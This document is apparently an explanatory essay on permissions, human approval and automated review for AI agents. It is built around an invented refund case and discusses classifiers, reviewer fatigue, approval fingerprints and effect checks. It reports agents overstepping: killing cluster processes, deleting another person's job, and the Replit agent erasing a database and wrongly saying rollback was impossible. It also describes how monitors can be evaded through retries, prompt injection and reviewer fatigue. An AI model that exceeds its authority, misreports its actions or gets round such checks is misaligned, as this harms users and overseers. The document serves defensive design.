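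An agent may also be a poor judge of which other agents to trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate rules for which permissions an agent can pass on, with an outside check if the agent doesn't know enough to decide. The shop can use a simpler rule that names the one agent allowed to receive the work.

### A scope for the refunds

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a permission for one task should specify. The shop fills in each item for the billing case:

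| Item | The shop's setting |
|---|---|
| Resources | The 1,200 orders on the incident list |
| Operation | Refund the duplicate charge to the original payment method |
| Amounts | At most $500 per refund, $10,000 per batch and $45,000 for the job |
| Expiry | 24 hours after the permission starts |
| Delegation | To the billing agent only, one batch at a time |
| Approval | Each batch, and each refund above $100 separately |

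Once the agent has corrected its 12 wrong order numbers and all 1,200 pass the validator's ledger check, the harness stores them as a fixed incident list that the agent can't add to. If more double charges turn up later, an employee has to extend the list, even if money is left under the $45,000 ceiling.

The refund tool has no argument for the destination, so the agent can't choose one. The processor returns each payment to the card or account it came from. This protects the shop against a message such as "please refund my new card instead", which could come from a customer or from a thief. Some refunds will fail because the customer has closed the account. The agent then reports the failure, and an employee contacts the customer and arranges another way to send the money.

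The expiry date matters because people tend to forget about permissions once a job is done. Operating systems have long had a way to avoid this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of `sudo`, a command that gives a user extra privileges for a particular task without granting them permanently. For high-stakes work, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends access that lasts only as long as the task. ConLeash can't express a rule such as "allow for today", so anyone using it would have to enforce the expiry in the harness or the credential.

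A 24-hour limit gives a reviewer a full working day for at least four batches and 36 separate refunds. With a one-hour limit, the shop would have to renew the permission several times, and each renewal would be another prompt to click through. If the permission lasted a month, the facts could change in the meantime. For example, some customers will ask their bank to reverse the duplicate charge, and the shop's ledger may not show the reversal straight away.

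The harness should check that the permission hasn't expired before each payment, not just when the reviewer approves the batch. If a batch is still running when the 24 hours end, the remaining refunds stop and need a new permission. The harness shouldn't renew the permission automatically. An employee should first check which orders haven't been refunded. The new permission should count the money already spent towards the same $45,000, because otherwise each renewal would give the agent another $45,000 to spend.

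## Deciding which requests go to a person

Even when a refund request passes validation, stays under every ceiling and falls within the agent's scope, the harness has to decide whether to refuse it, run it or ask a person. Asking is not always the cautious choice, because each question takes some of the attention the reviewer needs for the next one.

### Grounds for refusing, running or asking

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) check each request against deny rules, then allow rules, and send it to a person if neither applies. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Categories that are too coarse make the harness stop safe actions, while categories that are too fine become a burden to keep up to date.

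Much of what Claude Code runs without review in auto mode is allowed because it can be undone. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review them afterwards in version control, which keeps a history of changes. Whether a command can be undone sometimes depends on the situation. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to a saved state and destroys any unsaved work, so it is harmless only if the developer has saved everything. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code check for unsaved changes first and show the result to the classifier. In the invented billing case, looking up a charge changes nothing, but a mistaken refund is hard to undo because the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money.

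The shop's ceilings already sort refunds by amount, but a request can also be large because of how many programs it would affect. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

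Actions that affect outsiders deserve extra caution, since those people never agreed to risk being harmed by the agent's mistakes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for an article on its own website, so they may not be typical.

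Sometimes only the user knows what a request meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. The classifier treats anything the agent chose as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also treats a stated boundary such as "don't push" as a reason to block. But it finds the boundary by rereading the conversation each time, and compaction can remove it from the conversation, as happened with Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee.

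The shop could face a similar question if some customers complained about the double charge and accepted store credit. The ledger can show both charges and the credit, but not whether the owner also wants to refund the extra charge.

Microsoft has argued, in a response to the US standards agency NIST, that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. On that view, the shop could route the calls in its billing case like this:

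| Call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders and charges | Run | It changes nothing |
| Send the standard notice after a refund | Run | An employee wrote the text |
| Refund an order outside the incident list | Refuse | It is out of scope |
| Refund more than $500 | Refuse | It exceeds a hard limit |
| Pay a batch of refunds of $100 or less each | Ask | The total is large and hard to recover |
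| Pay one refund above $100 | Ask | The amount is unusual |
| Send a customer any other message | Ask | It affects an outsider |
| Refund a customer who accepted store credit | Ask | Only the owner knows the policy |

A call that matches none of these rules goes to a person.

### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, which Emre Turan published in June 2026, models what happens when a harness sends more and more requests to one person. Turan collected 125 actions a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules give the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scores the others. The harness runs every action below a chosen score and sends the rest to the person.

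Each decision has a cost:

| Correct label | Cost of running it automatically | Cost of sending it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If reviewers never made mistakes, it would be best under these penalties to ask about nearly everything. Escalating all 42 safe actions adds a penalty of 42, while running a single action that the harness should have blocked adds 50. Turan chose this 50-to-1 ratio, and a lower one would let the harness run more actions automatically.

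Turan then drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer and uses this formula:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests the person has already reviewed, and *C* is their capacity, the number they can review before their attention declines. *r*(*ℓ*) is the chance that they catch the next request if it is dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches any dangerous request among the first 25. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each additional request reviewed, to 50% after 50 requests and a minimum of 20% after 65.

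A dangerous action can now get through because the harness runs it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the first risk and increases the second. The simulation gives these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
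| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking a person about every action lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. Even 42% is high, partly because the risk scores are unreliable on such hard cases. "Dangerous" also includes actions that only needed approval, so not all of them would have caused serious harm.

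Doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 helps about as much as finding the best rate. It cuts the 57% to 39% even if the harness still escalates everything. A team might get a similar result by splitting the requests between two people, if each starts fresh.

These results come from a simulation, and nobody measured the fatigue curve. Turan acknowledges that the main finding follows directly from assuming that reviewers get worse as they review more. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the method, which lets a developer estimate how much adding a prompt would worsen the review of later prompts.

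An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the harness escalates 88% of routine actions, the attacker has a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time at either escalation rate. A fraudster could try this on the shop by opening dozens of trivial claims before the fraudulent one.

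### How many refund decisions one person can make

Suppose the shop's reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the harness sends her all 1,200 refunds one at a time. Under the formula, her reliability is 100% for the first 26 refunds, falls from 98% to 20% over the next 40, and stays at 20% for the other 1,134. The average is:

(26 + 23.6 + 226.8) / 1,200 ≈ 23%

The shop's own rules need far fewer decisions. The 1,164 refunds of $100 or less fit into four batches, and the 36 larger ones go to her separately, which makes 40 decisions if no questions about messages or store credit come up. Her average reliability is then:

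(26 + 11.9) / 40 ≈ 95%

The harness should also send the batches first, because each is worth about $9,000, while no single refund exceeds $500. If she reviewed the batches last, her reliability for them would be between 72% and 78%. If she had already reviewed 25 unrelated requests that morning, her average reliability for the 40 refund decisions would fall to 61%.

Lowering the threshold for separate review to $50 would give her 180 refunds to review separately. Under the formula, her average reliability on them would be only about 40%, even before counting any batches.

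All these figures assume that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which experiments contradict. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell to roughly 30% of its starting level after 50 or more prompts, which is within the range that the formula gives for such a load. But the model is far too generous about the starting level, which was only about 17% for these testers. Even the people in Yan's study caught only about 60%. Multiplying the model's averages by these rates gives a rough correction:

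| Catch rate of a fresh reviewer | 1,200 separate refunds | 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as the model assumes | 23% | 95% |
| 60%, as in Yan's study | 14% | 57% |
| 17%, as among Anthropic's testers | 4% | 16% |

Cutting the number of decisions makes the reviewer about four times as reliable in every row, but it can't turn a poor reviewer into a good one. The last column is also somewhat optimistic because the formula treats a batch of about 300 refunds as no harder to judge than a single one.

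### Disagreement over what counts as risky

Any routing rule depends on somebody's idea of risk. The labels in *Oversight Has a Capacity* are one person's judgements, so Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions: one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what would be expected by chance. The pragmatic persona considered 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

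No people took part in this test, and the personas differed by design, so the score doesn't measure how often human colleagues would agree. But most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, and two employees could easily differ over that. One might want to approve every message to a customer, while the other would consider that a waste of time. The shop's owner should settle such questions once, in written rules, because otherwise the outcome depends on who is on duty.

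Turan excludes questions with an objective answer, since anyone can measure which reviewer gets them right more often. For example, the shop can find out whether an order has two open charges more reliably by checking the ledger than by asking a reviewer. Whether an unhappy customer should get both a credit and a refund, however, is a matter of policy.

### Whether an AI reviewer can replace the person

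A harness can also send requests to a second AI model and ask a person only about those the model doesn't settle. Wang and colleagues argue against giving this model the final say. Users' instructions are often too vague to check an action against. "Fix this bug", for example, doesn't specify which changes are acceptable. Some of the missing information, such as how much risk the user will tolerate, appears nowhere in the conversation, so even a much better model couldn't find it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the second model. By contrast, the harness can apply a rule the user wrote, such as permission to read one folder, without inferring anything.

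Wang and colleagues accept that people can't keep up with today's approval prompts, but they would keep people involved and improve the prompts. They point to browser security warnings, which most users once ignored but which worked better after researchers redesigned them. AI could help by drafting rules for the user to edit, or by pointing out an ambiguity before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task.

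They also cited their April 2026 survey, which found no production system that automatically checked actions against the user's intent. That finding is out of date. Claude Code's auto mode was already available to some customers when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* on 25 March 2026. The survey may not have counted it because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview. OpenAI released an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in late April. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is now the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

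Wang and colleagues took the industry's choices as evidence that people were the more reliable judges. By the same reasoning, the industry's current choices suggest that people are the less reliable judges, but companies also have commercial reasons to interrupt their customers less often.

Their argument about missing information has held up better. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) hasn't given permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

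The classifier decides in two steps. A quick filter missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A slower second check of the flagged calls cut false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary calls but raised misses to 17% of overreaching actions. If a person did the second check instead, 10,000 ordinary calls would produce about 850 prompts, and a reviewer facing that many might well miss more overreaching actions than the software does.

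Companies have tried different defences against attackers who target the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, so a web page can't give it instructions directly and the agent can't persuade it to approve a request. As a result, though, it sometimes can't tell where the agent got a value, such as the name of a job. OpenAI's reviewer, described in *Auto-review*, sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to more text that an attacker may have written.

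Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested OpenAI's reviewer on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. They still found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they say it does not guarantee security.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review, though some of that improvement may come from the sandbox that Codex uses with automated review. OpenAI has since updated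 its reviewer.

Automated review clearly reduces the number of prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. With manual approval, people would have received all 720 requests, far more than any reviewer in Turan's model could handle. As with human reviewers, though, the automated reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the reviewer catches.

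Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers missed many dangerous commands. Those testers were clicking through prompts while doing another job. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It doesn't report what share of dangerous commands such careful reviewers catch, so its advice is based mostly on judgement.

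Some customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro had built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. An explicit "ask" rule makes Claude Code prompt the user even in auto mode, so teams don't have to remember to change modes.

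The shop could let an AI reviewer reject a batch of refunds but not approve one. If the reviewer rejected a batch by mistake, the agent would have to try again, and any bad batch it failed to reject would still need a person's decision. The reviewer could also tell that person about its doubts, for example that several customers had already received store credit.

### When automated review hands control back

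An agent whose request is blocked will often try another approach. The new approach may be safer, or it may be an attempt to get around the block. Automated reviewers therefore need a point at which they stop and involve a person.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and permission prompts return after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change either threshold. Until the agent reaches one of them, it receives the reason for each block and can continue, so a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry.

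OpenAI's Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, instead of presenting the next action for approval. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the automated reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let the user override that type of denial.

Both systems need the second threshold because a count of consecutive denials is easy to reset. In Codex, any result other than a denial sets the count back to zero, so an agent could make two bad requests, then a harmless one, and start again.

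After a series of blocked attempts, Claude Code returns to manual approval, but approving the prompted action also turns auto mode back on. The user may not have looked at the session for hours when they have to judge that action, and one careless click both runs it and removes the prompts that would have followed. A better prompt would list the blocked attempts and the reasons for them, then let the user say how the agent should proceed.

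Sometimes nobody is there to answer a request. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended the process if a run without a user reached either threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. Continuing suits an overnight job with many independent parts, but works less well when later steps depend on the blocked action.

In the billing case, the shop should stop the whole job after three refusals in a row, since every refund relies on the same incident list and ledger. The harness then sends an employee the refused calls and the reasons they were refused. If no one responds, the refunds wait until the 24-hour permission expires.

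## Showing the effects and running exactly what was approved

The refund requests that reach the shop's reviewer have already passed the validator and the ceilings, so her job is to decide whether the shop should pay them. She can do that only if the screen shows what the refunds would do. The harness then has to pay exactly the refunds she approved, even if an hour passes between her decision and the payment.

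### What the reviewer needs to see

Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* advises developers who build agents on its platform to show users exactly what an action will do, including all its arguments. As with the agent's first refund request, the arguments alone may not show that. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` shows the whole command, but the effects depend on the script's contents. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. It also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file.

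AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the main points highlighted so that reviewers don't have to read raw logs. The reasoning can help a reviewer understand an odd request. But an agent's summary can omit or misstate something important, so the facts shown to the reviewer should come from the systems that hold them.

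In the invented billing case, the reviewer sees the 36 refunds above $100 separately, and the owner decides about another 24, worth $1,200, for customers who accepted store credit. For the rest, the harness builds this screen from the ledger and the payment processor's records:

```
REFUND DUPLICATE CHARGES

Orders            1,140, all on the incident list
Total             $34,200
Largest refund    $98 (none above $100)
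Held back         60 refunds, $6,600
                  (36 above $100, 24 with store credit)
Processor shows   1,200 duplicate charges, $40,800
Also happens      Each customer gets the standard notice
Undo              Only if the customer returns the money
Before paying     Skip orders without two open charges
```

The total is above the $10,000 batch ceiling, so this screen gives an overview of the job, which the reviewer then approves in batches. Each batch gets a screen with the same lines, showing the figures for that batch. A link opens the full list of orders, sorted by amount.

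She can check the total against the processor's figures. The refunds on the screen and those held back add up to $40,800, a number that didn't come from the agent. A request for 61,000 orders would have stood out immediately, although Citigroup's trader clicked through a total that was just as wrong.

The "Undo" line also needs a reliable source. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit erased a live database belonging to the company SaaStr and said that a rollback was impossible. Restoring the data worked, according to *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin computer science lecture. An agent could just as easily describe an irreversible action as reversible, and a reviewer who believes it will probably approve the action more readily.

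If the harness can't work out one of these figures, it should not offer the "approve" button. Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing AI models, has a similar rule. Developers can write a custom display for each tool, for example to show the text around a proposed edit. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, if this display fails, Inspect rejects the call instead of falling back on a plainer version.

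Placeholder values are a related risk. Cloudflare's sample code for a list of pending expenses stores each amount as 0, with a comment that the real figure would come from elsewhere. The sample screen displays the stored amount as the heading of each request. A developer who copied the code and missed the comment would show reviewers a "$0" heading above a description with the correct amount.

### Holding changes until the user reviews them

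The refund screen shows a prediction based on records. For files, software can instead run the command, hold back the changes and show them to the user. YoloFS, a file system for AI agents, works this way.

Its developers began with the 290 public reports, mentioned earlier, of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. Another common cause, in 52 reports, was a filter that checked the text of a command but not its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the delete command `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Uninformative prompts contributed to the incidents in 31 reports, and some incidents had several causes. Public reports can't show how often agents damage files, because few people write about a session in which nothing went wrong. But they do show that agents can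 damage files even when a prompt or filter is in place.

The first of YoloFS's three mechanisms is staging. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees its own changes and can keep working with them. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit them itself.

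The second mechanism, snapshots, lets the agent correct its own mistakes. After each command, YoloFS saves the state of the files and shows the agent what changed. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the changes the agent reversed, so the user can still see them.

Progressive permission covers actions that staging can't reverse, such as reading a secret. Suppose the agent builds a program, and malicious code in one of the program's components tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show a harmless-looking build command. YoloFS lets the build start, pauses it when it tries to open the key, and asks the user about that file. The user can answer once or set a rule for the file or folder. If nobody answers, YoloFS denies access.

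To test self-correction, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as a code formatter or a clean-up script, also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in eight and restored the previous snapshot, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

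In the other three projects, the damage looked like part of the task. One script copied the source code to another folder for deployment and then deleted the original, and Claude Code took this for normal deployment behaviour. Because YoloFS had staged the changes, a user could still have rejected them. But no people took part in the test, and such damage might fool a person too.

A second test measured how often agents interrupted the user during 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

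| Agent | Average interactions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 98% |
| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini | 2.2 | 75% |

YoloFS more than halved how often Claude Code interrupted the user, with about the same success rate. Much of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS produced no prompts and Claude Code alone averaged 0.8. Codex interrupted the user as rarely as Claude Code with YoloFS did, because it ran commands in a sandbox and requested approval only when a command had to run outside it.

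A program answered the prompts in this test and always chose "allow", so the results don't measure how carefully a person would have read the prompts. The researchers also counted only the interactions that the agent had to wait for, so the 0.4 figure excludes the user's final review of the staged changes.

Staging works only for changes that the software can hold back. If a command sends an email, discarding the staged files doesn't recall the message. A leaked password "cannot be unread", as the researchers put it, though the user can change it. UT Austin's lecture makes a similar distinction. An agent may edit its own working copy without asking if it shows the differences afterwards, but a person must approve the exact action before the agent sends email or publishes grades. The shop's refunds need the same prior approval as emails, because the processor sends the money as soon as it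 accepts the request.

### Binding an approval to one request

For actions like these, the harness has to make sure it runs the same request the reviewer saw. The UT Austin lecture uses the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The stored request names the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. It also lists conditions that have to hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

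The software then computes a fingerprint of the request, also called a digest or hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns data of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the data produces a different result. The same request can be written in several ways, for example with its fields in another order, so the harness must first put it into a standard form. The approval record contains the fingerprint, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a single-use random code. Just before the action runs, the software computes the fingerprint again and stops if it has changed.

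An EU regulation from 2018 has a comparable rule for batches of payments. Under its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code a customer uses to authorise a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. A fingerprint is one possible answer because it is equally short for one payee and for thousands, but the customer can't tell from it whether the payees are the right ones.

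The fingerprint has to cover everything that determines the effect. If the shop fingerprinted the agent's original filter, "paid orders from last month", the matching orders could change while the text stayed the same. The harness therefore fingerprints the list of order numbers and amounts. Similarly, someone could change a script after the reviewer approved the command that runs it. In the quiz example, the request includes a separate fingerprint of the questions, so nobody can swap them after approval.

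A simplified version of the shop's final step looks like this:

```python
def run_batch(batch, approval, ledger, now):
    if now >= approval.expires:
        return "refused: approval has expired"
    if fingerprint(batch) != approval.fingerprint:
        return "refused: batch differs from the approved one"
    if not approval.claim_once():
        return "refused: approval already used"
    paid, skipped = [], []
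    for order_id, amount in batch:
        with ledger.lock(order_id):
            if ledger.duplicate_charge(order_id) == amount:
                pay(order_id, amount)
                paid.append(order_id)
            else:
                skipped.append(order_id)
    return paid, skipped
```

`claim_once` marks the approval as used before any money moves. If two copies of the program start at the same moment, only one can claim the approval.

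An approval should stay used even if the run fails. After a failure, it may be unclear whether the action happened, and restoring the approval could let it happen twice. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, a failed call uses up both its one-time permit and its share of the quota. The drawback is that the reviewer has to approve the same action again even when the failure was harmless. The shop can avoid some repeat approvals by letting the harness retry a refund within the same run, under the same idempotency key.

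The 15 minutes start when the reviewer approves. A separate setting limits how long a request can wait for her, which is seven days in Cloudflare's sample code. In the shop, a batch can wait until the agent's 24-hour permission expires, but once approved it has to start within 15 minutes. A longer limit would save little effort and leave more time for something to change.

An approval shouldn't switch off the other checks. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, express this as a condition that must hold before a tool call can start. In slightly simplified form:

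*G* = *checks* ∧ (¬*NeedHuman* ∨ *χ*) ∧ *active* ∧ (*n* < *L*)

*checks* is true if the call passes every rule about tools, arguments, callers and resources. *χ* is true if a person has approved this particular call, which matters only if the call needs approval. The run must still be active, and the number of tool calls so far, *n*, must be below the limit *L*, even for an approved call. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

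Lo and colleagues prove that, in their model, a call runs at most once and a rejected call can't run later. The proof assumes that the software never crashes and handles one call at a time. It doesn't cover approvals in Touba, the programming language they use for their experiments. In Touba, a person's "yes" lets a saved program continue and isn't tied to one prepared call. A developer who relies on that kind of approval has to add a check that the next action is the one the person saw.

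Resuming a paused run must not roll back the counters. Suppose the shop's harness saves the whole run while it waits, including the total of $9,000 the job has paid so far. During the wait, another batch pays $8,500. If the harness then restores the saved run, the total is still $9,000, and the agent can spend the $8,500 again. The shop should keep the totals, including reserved money, in one shared record outside the saved run.

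Resuming can cause a different error if the software repeats steps it has already finished. Cloudflare's system restarts the agent's code from the beginning after an approval, but takes the results of completed calls from a log. It then runs the approved call and continues.

### When the facts change before the run

A fingerprint detects changes to the request but not to its circumstances. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but a senior employee now has to decide.

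One system records the facts behind each approval, such as the estimate, the approver's authority and the policy version. If one of these facts changes, the approval becomes invalid and the system makes a new decision. Unrelated changes have no effect. If an estimate approved at $4,800 changes and then returns to $4,800, the old approval stays invalid, because someone should look at what happened in between.

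In a scripted test of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and arranged compensation for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck anything, so the test illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works better than an ordinary check just before payment.

Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, is stricter. Users can save a plan of proposed changes and apply it later. Terraform gives each new record of the infrastructure a higher number and stores the current number with the plan. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the stored number must equal the latest record's number when the user applies the plan. Even an irrelevant change to the record makes Terraform reject the plan. This rule is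 easy to enforce, and nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter, but people may have to prepare the same plan repeatedly in a busy system.

Suppose three of the 1,140 customers phone the shop after the harness has prepared the refunds, and staff refund their orders by hand, $90 in total, before the agent's refunds run. Under Terraform's rule, those three payments would invalidate the reviewer's approval, and she would have to approve nearly the same list again. On a day with many calls, this could happen to every batch.

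The shop uses a narrower rule. The harness skips any order that no longer has two open charges, and this condition is shown on the screen, so the reviewer approves it too. At the final check, the harness drops the three orders, releases the $90 reserved for them and reports the change to her. The remaining 1,137 refunds total $34,110.

UT Austin's lecture would have the software stop and prepare a new request after any such change, which is the better rule for many actions. Dropping items is safe here because the refunds don't depend on each other. But in a job that copies files and then deletes the originals, skipping one copy but not the matching deletion would destroy the file. If the final check would drop more than 20 orders, the shop's harness stops before paying any of them, because a few phone calls probably don't explain the difference. The harness never adds an order or raises an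 amount without a new approval.

An order must not change between the last check and the payment. If an employee refunds an order a second after the harness checks it, the customer could get the money twice. The lock in the code prevents this by reserving each order while the harness checks it and pays the refund, but only if the staff's manual refund screen uses the same lock.

Some sample code doesn't recheck a request after it is approved. Cloudflare's expense example validates an expense, waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the expense as it stood before the wait. The example only demonstrates how to pause, but a developer who uses it for real payments needs to validate the expense again after approval.

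### When the reviewer edits the request

A reviewer may spot a small mistake that she could fix herself. Rejecting the whole request requires another round with the agent, but if she edits it, it is no longer the request that the harness checked.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, offers both approaches. With user confirmation, the application shows the person the function and its parameters, and the person answers CONFIRM or DENY, as described in AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. The answer can't change the request.

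The alternative is return of control, in which the agent prepares the call and the application runs it. According to AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, the application receives the parameters with a unique identifier and sends back the result with the same identifier. Before running the call, the application can let the user edit the parameters.

AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* shows how a user's edit can invalidate a check the agent has already made. An employee asks for three days off, and the agent checks that five are available. The application then shows a form, where the employee changes the three days to 100. The agent's check covered only three days, so the application's own software has to catch the error when it receives the final request.

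Inspect lets a person at the terminal approve or reject a call, or end the test. The person can't edit the call, because the built-in screen has no way to enter a changed one. Developers can write their own approver that changes a call's arguments, but it can't switch to another tool. It has to supply every argument in full, and the call doesn't run if Inspect can't convert the new values back into exactly what the approver chose. The log keeps both the original call and the changed one, so readers can tell the agent's values from the approver's.

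These rules cover only the form of the edited call. Inspect can't detect that an employee has only five days of leave, so a tool that books leave must check that too. Inspect also validates arguments before anyone sees them, then runs the tool with values rebuilt from the approved text, which prevents the screen from showing one value while the tool receives another.

The choice between the two designs depends on what the reviewer knows. An employee knows when she wants to go on holiday, so it makes sense to let her correct the date. The shop's reviewer has no better source for refund amounts than the ledger, and editing them by hand would risk a typing mistake like the one that started the Citigroup incident. The shop therefore lets her remove orders from a batch but not add any or change an amount.

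After an edit, the harness reruns the validator and the ceiling checks, shows her the new total, and computes a new fingerprint when she approves. It also has to tell the agent which orders she removed. Otherwise, the agent might write to those customers about refunds they never received, or notice the missing refunds and request them again.

### Comparing the result with the approval

Even an unchanged request can have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid, a change the reviewer approved. The database reports success, but a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also creates a notification that was not part of the approval.

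Their system, EffectMatch, compares two lists. *A* contains the changes that the approval allows, and *E* contains the changes that the action actually made. There are three possible results:

- **Exact**: the record of changes is complete, and *E* = *A*.
- **Diverged**: the record is complete, but *E* ≠ *A*.
- **Indeterminate**: the system can't establish whether it has seen every change.

For the invoice, *A* has one item and *E* has two, so the result is "diverged". EffectMatch runs the change inside a database transaction, which keeps it provisional until a final commit. This lets EffectMatch cancel both the payment status and the notification. Later steps, such as reconciling the accounts, can't start unless the result is exact. The agent can't write either list, because it would then be checking its own work.

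Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 tasks from online shopping, customer support and travel. They wrote down the correct outcome of each task, then introduced faults such as a missing change or a wrong value. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with an incorrect outcome and accepted all 36 fault-free runs. A simpler safeguard, which discarded changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 incorrect outcomes.

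In a separate test with three database tasks, software that checked only the submitted commands also missed every hidden fault, because the faults came from triggers and not from the commands themselves.
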